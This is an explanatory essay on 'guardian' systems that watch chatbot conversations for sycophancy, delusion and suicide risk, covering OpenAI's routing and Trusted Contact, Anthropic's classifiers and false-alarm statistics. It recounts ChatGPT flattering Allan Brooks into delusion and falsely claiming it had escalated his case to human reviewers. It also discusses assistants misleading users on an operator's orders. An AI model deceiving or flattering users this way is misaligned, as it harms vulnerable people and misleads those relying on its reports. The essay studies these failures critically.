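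The router's role has since shrunk. On 11 December 2025, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to reasoning models. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, noted that these users also lost distress routing. OpenAI justified the change by saying that their new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. They may have lost little, since the router had been sending conversations involving distress to an Instant model since October. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but in February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which eliminated much of the reason for switching. OpenAI's release notes list no further change to distress routing up to the end of May 2026. It is unclear whether distress routing still operates for paying subscribers in late 2026.

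OpenAI's newer method is closer to EmoGuard. In May 2026, OpenAI began carrying safety notes between conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the assistant reads them before it replies. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct them.

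### Hidden correction or visible advice?

Correction can happen before the user reads anything, through a router or a guardian that checks drafts, whereas the warden's notes arrived after the assistant had made its case. It also needs none of the user's attention, so it can't cause the fatigue that 13 warnings in one conversation might. And it may work where warnings fail. The banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment left people just as convinced that they were right, but an assistant that asked about the other person's side might not have convinced them in the first place. No experiment has yet tested this with a hidden guardian and real users.

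The main weakness of a private note to the assistant is that the assistant has to cooperate. Expecting cooperation is reasonable when the assistant is flattering someone by mistake, but much less reasonable when a broker has instructed it to sell a particular fund, because the guardian's advice then conflicts with the broker's instructions. A warden doesn't need the assistant's cooperation, and its warning also prompts the user to be careful with the next recommendation. Hidden correction leaves the user's trust in the assistant intact, even if it is undeserved.

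Users also can't contest a judgement they don't know about. Suppose a woman is drafting a eulogy for her father with an assistant's help, and a router misclassifies her sadness as a crisis. The next paragraph is in a different voice and suggests that she call a helpline. She may conclude that the assistant has become worse at writing. If she thinks to ask, she can learn the name of the model, but not how the router classified her or how to change that. A visible note would let her explain, or dismiss it and carry on. But a man who believes an intelligence agency is following him would also dismiss the note, and he is the person it is most important to reach.

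Mistakes will be common in either design. If 1% of queries were harmful, about 85% of GuardAdvisor's "harmful" labels would be wrong, even with its low false alarm rate. Sending those labels to the assistant spares users the baseless warnings, and a capable assistant may recognise that a note doesn't fit the conversation. But if the assistant follows a mistaken note, the user gets a worse answer without knowing why, and the developer gets at most a vague complaint about quality. Mistaken warnings also do harm, as when the warden talked people out of good decisions, but users can compare a warning with the facts and report it.

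A system could correct the reply and tell the user it did. OpenAI already does something similar for requests about cybersecurity and biology. It says users of its coding tools may see a message that a request needs additional safety checks, with the option to retry on a faster model. A notice about distress would need more careful wording, because wrongly telling someone that they seem unwell can hurt them, and even a correct notice can frighten them. The notice could describe the change to the reply instead of the person. For example, the woman writing the eulogy might see a note that a different model wrote the last paragraph because the subject was sensitive, with a button to restore the original.

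## What have the classifiers that companies already run shown?

Large AI companies already run classifiers on far more conversations than any guardian prototype has processed. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content wrongly block very few ordinary requests. Few accuracy figures have been published for classifiers that detect distress or delusion. In the best-known cases, classifiers flagged the problem, or could have, and nobody stepped in, which suggests that accuracy is not the only weakness.

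### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, the Canadian businessman who later helped Moore and colleagues find participants, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT in May 2025. He had no history of mental illness. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world rested on him. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Brooks broke free after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini happened to do some of what a guardian is meant to do, but only because Brooks consulted it.

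Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports running some of OpenAI's own classifiers on them. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the study of emotional use for which OpenAI and MIT developed these classifiers. The classifiers use a language model to answer narrow questions about a message, such as whether the chatbot is affirming that the user is unique. OpenAI ran them on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for the study, so it could apply them at scale.

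In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, Adler found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with him and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Adler ran the classifiers months later, on a conversation he already knew had gone badly. His results show that the tools could have flagged ChatGPT's replies at the time, but not that OpenAI saw such flags and ignored them. Like Moore and colleagues' results, they lack a comparison with ordinary conversations, which matters because ChatGPT was flattering many people that spring.

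To see how much the missing comparison matters, suppose that a guardian raises an alarm when at least 15 of the last 20 replies show unwavering agreement, and that each reply is independent of the others.

| Share of replies that show unwavering agreement | Chance of an alarm on a given run of 20 replies |
|---|---|
| 85%, roughly as in Brooks's case | 93% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.004% |

If 30% of replies in ordinary conversations showed unwavering agreement, this crude rule would distinguish those conversations from Brooks's almost perfectly. If 60% did, it would falsely flag about one ordinary run in eight. Real replies are not independent, so the actual false alarm rates would probably be higher. OpenAI could easily measure how often ordinary replies show such agreement, but outside researchers would need a large sample of ordinary chats.

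### A false promise to escalate

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he pressed it on whether this was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

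These claims had no basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims convincing enough to ask the company about them.

Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. He described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, a second reply explained that chatbots can make things up and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, without success. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

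A false assurance like this can be worse than none, because someone who believes help is on the way may stop looking for it. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate, current list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly. An assistant could also invent a message from a guardian, so the guardian's notices should appear somewhere the assistant can't write, in a form it can't imitate.

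### Flags that led to no action

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in a lawsuit over his death that OpenAI's live monitoring systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* (2025). The complaint alleges that 181 of these flags had confidence scores above 50%, including 23 above 90%, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

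If the figures are right, an operator who ignored every score below 90% would still have had 23 flags to act on, and the weekly count was rising, so the threshold was not the main problem. A single flag might be a false alarm, but several months of them would justify human review.

OpenAI has acknowledged problems with its thresholds in other cases. It explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. At that time, a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban their accounts. For suicidal users, OpenAI relied on ChatGPT itself to recommend a helpline.

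A New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when it received the first accounts of delusional conversations. So probably no one at OpenAI received a live warning about Brooks.

OpenAI's employees also noticed sycophancy in a ChatGPT update, known internally as HH, before its release. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried HH and found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the newspaper that the team set up a channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway because it had performed well on other measures. According to another part of the investigation, reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the study with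 MIT prompted a proposal to remind heavy users to take breaks, but OpenAI shelved the proposal for months.

Detection without action protects nobody, but these cases don't establish that action would have worked. A warning might not have persuaded Brooks, and a helpline message does little for someone who has already seen dozens. A response can also come too late. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a man with several psychiatric diagnoses who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. The first replies seemed to encourage his anger. The safety filters activated only later, and ChatGPT then urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day.

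### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's most complete attempt to connect a classifier to outside help is Trusted Contact, which it launched on 7 May 2026. It lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

1. The user opts in by choosing an adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and either of them can end the arrangement later.
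2. An automated system looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If the system flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

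This design addresses several of the earlier failures. A flag leads to a specific action, a person reviews the flag before that action is taken, and the user learns of it before anyone else does. OpenAI's router, by contrast, switched models without automatically notifying the user. According to the help page, if the user receives no notice, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will be sent. Users can therefore check claims like those ChatGPT made to Brooks, if they can tell a real notice from an invented one.

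According to its current help page, Trusted Contact covers only suicide, though the launch announcement referred to self-harm more broadly. It does not cover dependency, and it would probably have had no reason to flag Brooks's conversations, since he believed he was saving the world.

Each step also reduces the number of at-risk users for whom an alert is sent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of at-risk users have enrolled, the classifier detects 80% of them, and reviewers confirm 90% of those flags. Alerts would then be sent for 3.6% of at-risk users (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9). Perfect detection and review would raise this to only 5%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 7.2%.

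Enrolment may therefore matter more than accuracy. NPR reported in September that the feature was hard to find and that setting it up might be challenging for someone in crisis (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). The contact must also accept before the feature works, so it offers little to someone who first discovers it during a crisis. OpenAI could invite people to enrol when they create an account or while they are well.

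OpenAI already offered parents of teenagers a similar alert if they had linked their accounts, but early outside tests were discouraging. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT's version for teenagers an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had not produced the promised alerts. Parents who rely on alerts that fail to arrive may be worse off than if they had never relied on them.

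### The people who read flagged chats

Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they read slowly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One former reviewer, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's one-hour target applies to Trusted Contact alerts, a much narrower task, so the company could meet it and still have a long backlog of other messages.

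A backlog in human review would be hard to avoid. At the rate OpenAI published in October 2025, about 1.35 million of its 900 million weekly users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on one conversation from each of them would take 112,500 hours a week, the full-time work of about 2,800 reviewers, and false alarms would add to that.

If only 1% of those users had enrolled in Trusted Contact, 28 reviewers would be enough. Asking people to opt in therefore respects their choice and keeps the work manageable. A company that enrolled everyone by default would need far more reviewers or a much stricter classifier. Cases of delusion or dependency would take longer to review, because a reviewer might have to read weeks of conversation to understand one.

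### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic uses a less intrusive response. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a small model that scans conversations on its Claude app for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner shows ways to reach human support, such as a helpline in the user's country. No reviewer has to confirm the flag first. A false alarm only irritates the user briefly, so Anthropic can include fiction, which would not be workable in a system that contacted relatives.

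Anthropic did not publish this classifier's sensitivity or specificity. It did publish scores for Claude's own replies, which indicate how much harder long conversations are. Claude Opus 4.5, its newest large model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of difficult conversations with several turns.

Meta has run a comparable system on Facebook since 2017, for posts rather than chats. *Under the hood* (2018), by Facebook's engineers, reports that early versions confused real risk with figures of speech, such as a student complaining that homework made them want to die. The engineers improved the classifier by training it on posts that users had reported but human reviewers had found harmless. They also gave it the comments under each post, because friends' questions about whether someone is all right are good evidence that something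 is wrong. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such comments, and the assistant's replies are a poor substitute when the assistant may be contributing to the user's problem.

### Classifiers for weapons-related content

The most accurate published results are for classifiers that guard against a different kind of danger. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of classifiers that stops Claude from giving help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The system uses a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but forbids instructions for making mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of allowed and forbidden examples in many styles and languages, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

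One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through as soon as it detects a problem. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to obtain forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

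*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refuses less ordinary traffic and uses less computation than the earlier one. A check that needs very little computation screens all traffic using the signals Claude computes internally while it writes, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. That classifier reads the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the request. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%.

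A guardian with that false alarm rate would be far more useful than current prototypes. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Suppose a guardian caught 90% of these.

| False alarm rate | Source of the rate | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | SHIELD | 1.3% |
| 0.38% | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 15% |
| 0.05% | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 58% |

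The comparison is rough because the developers measured these rates on single exchanges, not whole conversations. But it gives a sense of how accurate a guardian would need to be for most of its flags to be right. The two-stage design would also suit a guardian, since the first check would use far less compute than having a large model reread the conversation after every message.

### Why a state of mind is harder to classify

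Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, so a classifier can identify them without information about the user's life. A written rule can cover most cases, and experts who disagree about a case can improve the rule. Clinicians, however, need facts about a person that a transcript leaves out, and rewriting a policy can't supply them.

Clear rules also make training examples easier to produce. A model that can distinguish mustard from mustard gas can write thousands of correct examples of each. A model can write thousands of delusional conversations too, but they will follow the patterns it associates with delusion, which may not cover cases like Brooks's. Detection of delusion is also harder to test. Anthropic could pay people to try to defeat its weapons classifiers and then check whether the answers contained forbidden information, but it would be unethical to induce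 a delusional spiral in someone to measure how soon a guardian detects it.

The right response is also simpler when someone asks for help making a weapon. Refusing is correct for almost anyone who asks, whereas refusing to talk to a frightened person may leave them more isolated. A classifier's errors do less harm when the response is gentler. OpenAI tested the safety notes that its assistant reads before replying and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

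A guardian's task is easier in one respect than that of a weapons classifier, which skilled people try to get past, because most users in a spiral have no reason to hide it. They describe their beliefs openly and at length, as Brooks did for a million words. Written rules can also cover some of the assistant's behavior. For example, a classifier could have caught ChatGPT's false claims that it had sent reports to OpenAI, and it would not have needed to assess Brooks's state of mind.

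## What do false alarms cost?

A guardian that looks accurate in a test can be wrong nearly every time it flags something in ordinary use, because the problems it looks for are rare. The harm depends on what happens after the flag. Showing the user a mistaken note wastes a few seconds, but calling the user's mother by mistake can damage their relationship.

### A million users in one week

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700 in every million users. Suppose a guardian checks each of a million users once that week, with the sensitivity (59.4%) and specificity (94.9%) that SHIELD had in its test.

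| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the problem | 416 | 284 | 700 |
| Users without it | About 51,000 | About 948,000 | 999,300 |

Only about 0.8% of the guardian's flags would be correct. Across ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, it would raise about 46 million false alarms a week.

With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 per million users, and 29% of flags would be correct. That optimistically assumes the guardian would still catch 416 people, but a stricter threshold usually means more missed cases. In *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, a model that predicts suicidal behaviour from health records caught 63% of cases at a specificity of 80%, 23% at 95%, and 2% (one person out of 52) at 99%. If a guardian's sensitivity dropped to 5% at the stricter setting, it would catch 35 of the 700, and only about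 3% of its flags would be correct.

All these figures are illustrative. SHIELD's error rates come from synthetic exchanges labelled by one clinician, and they measure how well it detects inappropriate replies, not psychosis in users. The rates are also imprecise. Ben-Zion and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 92.4% to 96.6% for the specificity, which would put the false alarms between 34,000 and 76,000. Confirming a specificity of 99.9% would take a much larger test, because a guardian that made no mistakes on SHIELD's 433 harmless replies could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.7%.

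False alarms also add up across a user's conversations, just as they do across the replies in one conversation. At SHIELD's rate of 5.1%, someone who has 20 harmless conversations has about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 2%, but it would reach 65% within a year for someone who has 20 conversations every week.

In practice, the false alarms would cluster among certain users. A novelist writing a paranoid narrator might trigger the guardian repeatedly, while someone who only asks for recipes never does. In the extreme case, the same 5.1% of users would receive all the false alarms, one in every conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be more likely to flag some value systems or demographic groups than others, so the people in that 5.1% might share similar values or backgrounds.

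### When is a flag worth acting on?

Let p be the probability that a flagged problem is real, B the benefit of intervening when it is, and C the cost of intervening when it isn't. Both are measured against doing nothing. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a person's threshold how bad they consider a missed case compared with an unnecessary intervention. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as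 bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The table applies the rule to three responses a guardian might trigger. The values are invented, and one unit is the harm done by one mistaken note.

| Response | B | C | Intervene when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissable note | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Change of model | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| Call to a relative | 100 | 200 | 67% |

The call does the most good when the flag is right, but it has by far the highest threshold because it reveals something private and can't be undone. None of the three responses would be justified if only 0.8% of flags were right. At 29%, the note and the change of model would both be justified, but the change of model has the higher expected value (about 7 units, against 5 for the note), so an operator should compare the responses with one another as well as with doing nothing.

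The value of B for a note depends on how many people heed it. Nobody has measured how many people in a delusional spiral would heed one, but if only one in five did, B would fall from 20 to 4 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%.

The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a model's confidence score often isn't one. Suppose developers adjust a guardian on a test set in which half the conversations show the problem, until 90% of the conversations it scores at 90% are real cases. In a population where only 0.07% of conversations show the problem, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 0.6%. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) criticize research on suicide prediction for almost entirely overlooking calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed rates.

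Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that a low share of correct flags can be acceptable. They cite an economic model of US primary care in which safety planning and telephone calls were cost-effective even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, needed 1.7%. So a 0.8% share of correct flags, as in the worked example, doesn't by itself make a guardian useless. But the possible benefit in that model was preventing a suicide attempt, and their argument depends on the flag itself doing no harm.

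### Worse decisions

The rule can also help decide whether to switch a guardian on. In Wachowiak and colleagues' user study, the warden reduced dishonest assistants' success by 35 points and honest assistants' success by 8.6 points. If losing a good decision matters as much as avoiding a bad one, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of assistants are dishonest (8.6 ÷ (35 + 8.6)). In the simulations, the break-even point was about 40%.

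This comparison is crude because some of the 8.6 points reflect harmless caution about file access, and because falling for a scam is usually worse than picking the second-best fund. If avoiding one bad decision counted as much as losing ten good ones, the break-even point would fall to about 2.4%. Even so, a warden like this one makes more sense for someone dealing with an unfamiliar sales chatbot than for someone using an ordinary assistant all day.

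### Warnings that people stop reading

The best evidence on repeated warnings comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports a study that asked people to download and evaluate three phone apps a day for three weeks. A warning listed the permissions each app wanted, and about a third of the warnings included a risky one. The 102 people in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%.

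Vance and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to habituation, a response that weakens with repetition. In a separate five-day experiment, their brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention fell in the same way and recovered only partly overnight. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes earlier brain-scan research in which the response had already weakened by the second showing. It adds that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one context may ignore them in similar ones. A user who has dismissed a dozen notes about flattery might therefore dismiss the first one about a delusion.

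Another explanation for the fall to 55% is that people may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger, since nothing bad happened when they installed the risky apps. If most of a guardian's flags are wrong, its users would be largely right to conclude the same. Changing the look of the notes would then be a poor remedy, because it would draw more attention to false alarms.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues instead gave AI Watchdog's cartoon dog the same bark for every detection, so that users learn what it means. The wording of each note varies with the conversation, which may slow habituation somewhat. But people received about 13 notes in a 30-to-40-minute session, nearly three times as many as Vance and colleagues' participants saw in a day.

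In hospitals, between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and intensive care nurses respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. US regulators have attributed deaths to the resulting fatigue. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. If only 0.8% of a guardian's flags were correct, 99.2% would be false, which is near the top of the range for patient monitors. However, an individual user would receive far fewer alarms than a nurse.

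People may tire of alerts because of how many they get and how often those repeat, rather than simply with time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to about 1.6 million computer alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated clinics may explain part of the pattern. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts about drug interactions and allergies, even though checking prescriptions is part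 of their job.

Both lines of research suggest that a guardian should send few notes and avoid repeating itself. They also expose a gap in the decision rule, which treats each note separately. A mistaken note wastes a few seconds of the user's time and also makes the next note less likely to work, so the true C is higher than the lost time alone.

### Insult, silence and reviewers' time

A false alarm about delusion or dependency implies that something is wrong with the user, whereas one about manipulation implies a fault in the assistant. In *The perceptions and attitudes of obstetric staff and midwives*, an interview study in Shenzhen, maternity staff worried that wrongly identifying a woman as mentally ill would add to her stress or make her fear stigma. The study reports their opinions and did not measure harm. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic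 label* notes that screening people without symptoms can make healthy people see themselves as sick. *Discussing the potential consequences of a diagnostic label before routine non-cancer screening* cites a systematic review that found a short-term rise in anxiety after health screening, but unclear longer-term effects.

Patients usually know they are taking a screening test, and a clinician can explain the result. A chatbot user may be asking for help with a poem when the guardian's note appears. A false alarm could therefore be more insulting than it is in a clinic, or users might dismiss it as they would a bad film recommendation. No experiment has compared reactions in the two settings.

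False alarms could also teach people in distress to say less. Suppose a woman with no intention of harming herself tells an assistant that some nights she wishes she wouldn't wake up, and her sister gets an alert. The next time she feels that way, she may choose milder words or tell nobody, and the guardian will lose the evidence it needs. The operator might mistake her silence for success, because both flags and complaints would fall. How often this happens is unknown. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* quotes a related concern from critics of suicide prediction, that inaccurate flags would subject many patients to "excessive intrusion or coercion". The same critics worry that clinicians will be falsely reassured when a patient isn't flagged. Users of a guardian could make that mistake too, and in the worked example 284 of the 700 people with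 a real problem would not be flagged.

Lost reviewer time is the easiest harm to estimate. If each review takes five minutes, reading every flag in the worked example would take about 4,300 hours a week. That would take 107 full-time reviewers per million users, with more than ten hours of reading for each real case. At a specificity of 99.9% and the same sensitivity, three reviewers would be enough.

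Reviewing false alarms also takes time from other work. A Canadian guideline, *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*, warns that screening everyone with a questionnaire could leave less time in appointments for other health concerns. Such screening also misses cases, even though depression is far more common than the problem in the worked example. Of every 100 women screened, about eight have depression, and the questionnaire misses three of those eight.

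### Ways to reduce false alarms, and what they miss

One remedy is to wait for several flags before acting. Suppose a guardian judges each reply separately with SHIELD's error rates, and that in a delusional spiral 30% of the assistant's replies are inappropriate. (Chatbots endorsed a delusion in about that share of their messages in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.) If errors are independent, the results for a conversation with 20 replies are:

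| Flags required | Harmless conversations flagged | Spirals flagged within 20 replies | Average wait in a spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% | 5 replies |
| 3 | 8% | 83% | 14 replies |
| 5 | 0.3% | 43% | 23 replies |

Requiring five flags nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the spirals in the first 20 replies. This may be acceptable for a spiral that lasts weeks, because the guardian will have many more replies to judge. It is a bad rule for catching manipulation before a purchase, because the user may decide after three replies. It also does little to prevent false alarms for the novelist, whose paranoid narrator would keep triggering flags.

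A larger model or a person can do a second check on only the flagged cases. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases in the worked example and rejects 98% of the false alarms. About 374 real cases and 1,000 false alarms would remain, so 27% of the flags would be correct, up from 0.8%. The second check would also miss another 42 real cases and add some delay. A second model would do worse than this if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both learned from similar data.

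In school screening, a second stage can greatly narrow the group referred to care. In *Important Variables When Screening for Students at Suicidal Risk*, a questionnaire identified 71.5% of one group of French students as at risk, and clinicians referred 16.2% to mental health care after interviewing them. The questionnaire flagged 61 of 1,007 students as emergencies, and 27 of those were referred to treatment. The paper defends the low cut-off on the grounds that a higher one might have missed students in danger. It also cites research in which people with false positive results had more difficulty in daily life than the general population. Some of a guardian's false alarms may likewise involve people who would welcome help, even though they don't have the problem it flagged.

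Graded responses match the strength of the intervention to the evidence. With the invented values above, a guardian could do nothing below 5%, show a note above that, change the model at a somewhat higher probability, and ask a person to consider calling a relative only above 67%. This avoids treating someone at 66% as safe and someone at 68% as an emergency. But if the guardian must try each step in turn, it will be slow to reach the last step, which a person who has described a plan to die tonight needs immediately. The lowest step also needs a separate limit, because at a 5% threshold up to 19 of every 20 notes could be wrong and still satisfy the rule. An operator could cap the number of notes per week, but this would withhold some correct ones.

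The last remedy is to let users choose the threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that the weights that determine it are subjective and vary from patient to patient, and the same must be true of chatbot users. Few people could choose a probability directly, but many could say how many needless notes they would accept for one useful one. Someone who would accept nine is choosing a threshold of 10%, while someone who would accept only one is choosing 50% and will miss more real problems.

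Letting users set the guardian's threshold works well for notes about sales pressure or flattery, where the user bears the harm from both false alarms and missed warnings. It works less well for delusion, because someone who sees every note as part of a plot may set the threshold so high that the guardian never contacts them again.

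## Is a separate guardian better than a better assistant?

If assistants stopped flattering users, manipulating them and reinforcing their delusions, a guardian would rarely be needed. Some recent models have improved enough to make better assistants a serious alternative. For mistakes the developer wants to fix, better training probably helps more people than a guardian would, because it reaches every user and needs no warnings. The case for a guardian is stronger when someone has instructed the assistant to mislead the user, or when a long conversation has led the assistant to adopt the user's beliefs. But a guardian may add little if it has the same weaknesses as the assistant.

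### How much assistants have improved

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *DelusionEval*, which replays excerpts of up to 20 messages from harmful transcripts. The model under test answers each user message in turn, but its answers are not added to the conversation, so every model responds to the same history. GPT-5.1 then judges each answer for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

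| Replies from | Delusional | Romantic or relational | Helped with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots on these measures and on sycophancy, though none was free of the behaviours. Part of the improvement comes from the researchers choosing excerpts with especially bad replies, since even the same model would usually do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o wrote almost two thirds of the original replies, and its delusional rate was far lower when the researchers ran it again. Comparing this second run of GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is fairer, and still shows a drop of more than two thirds.

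Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 gave relational replies about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). A small Qwen model had one of the lowest delusional rates, about 13%, but discouraged harm in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

A model's safety seems to depend more on its developer than on its release date. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a 116-turn conversation in which a fictional user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.51. The other four models were released within a month of each other in late 2025. Grok 4.1 Fast (1.91) and Gemini 3 Pro (1.60) were no safer than GPT-4o, while Claude Opus 4.5 (0.26) and GPT-5.2 Instant (0.12)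 were much safer. Nicholls told 404 Media, for *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, that the progress shows safer models are feasible, but that developers are under pressure to release models quickly and have incentives to make them engaging.

Training can also protect people against deliberate manipulation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models could push beliefs in either direction, and people trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, but a dishonest operator would leave that instruction out. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them, which is more useful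 because it doesn't depend on the operator's good will. However, a broker's assistant can steer a client towards an expensive fund using only true statements, so neither the instruction nor this kind of refusal would necessarily stop it.

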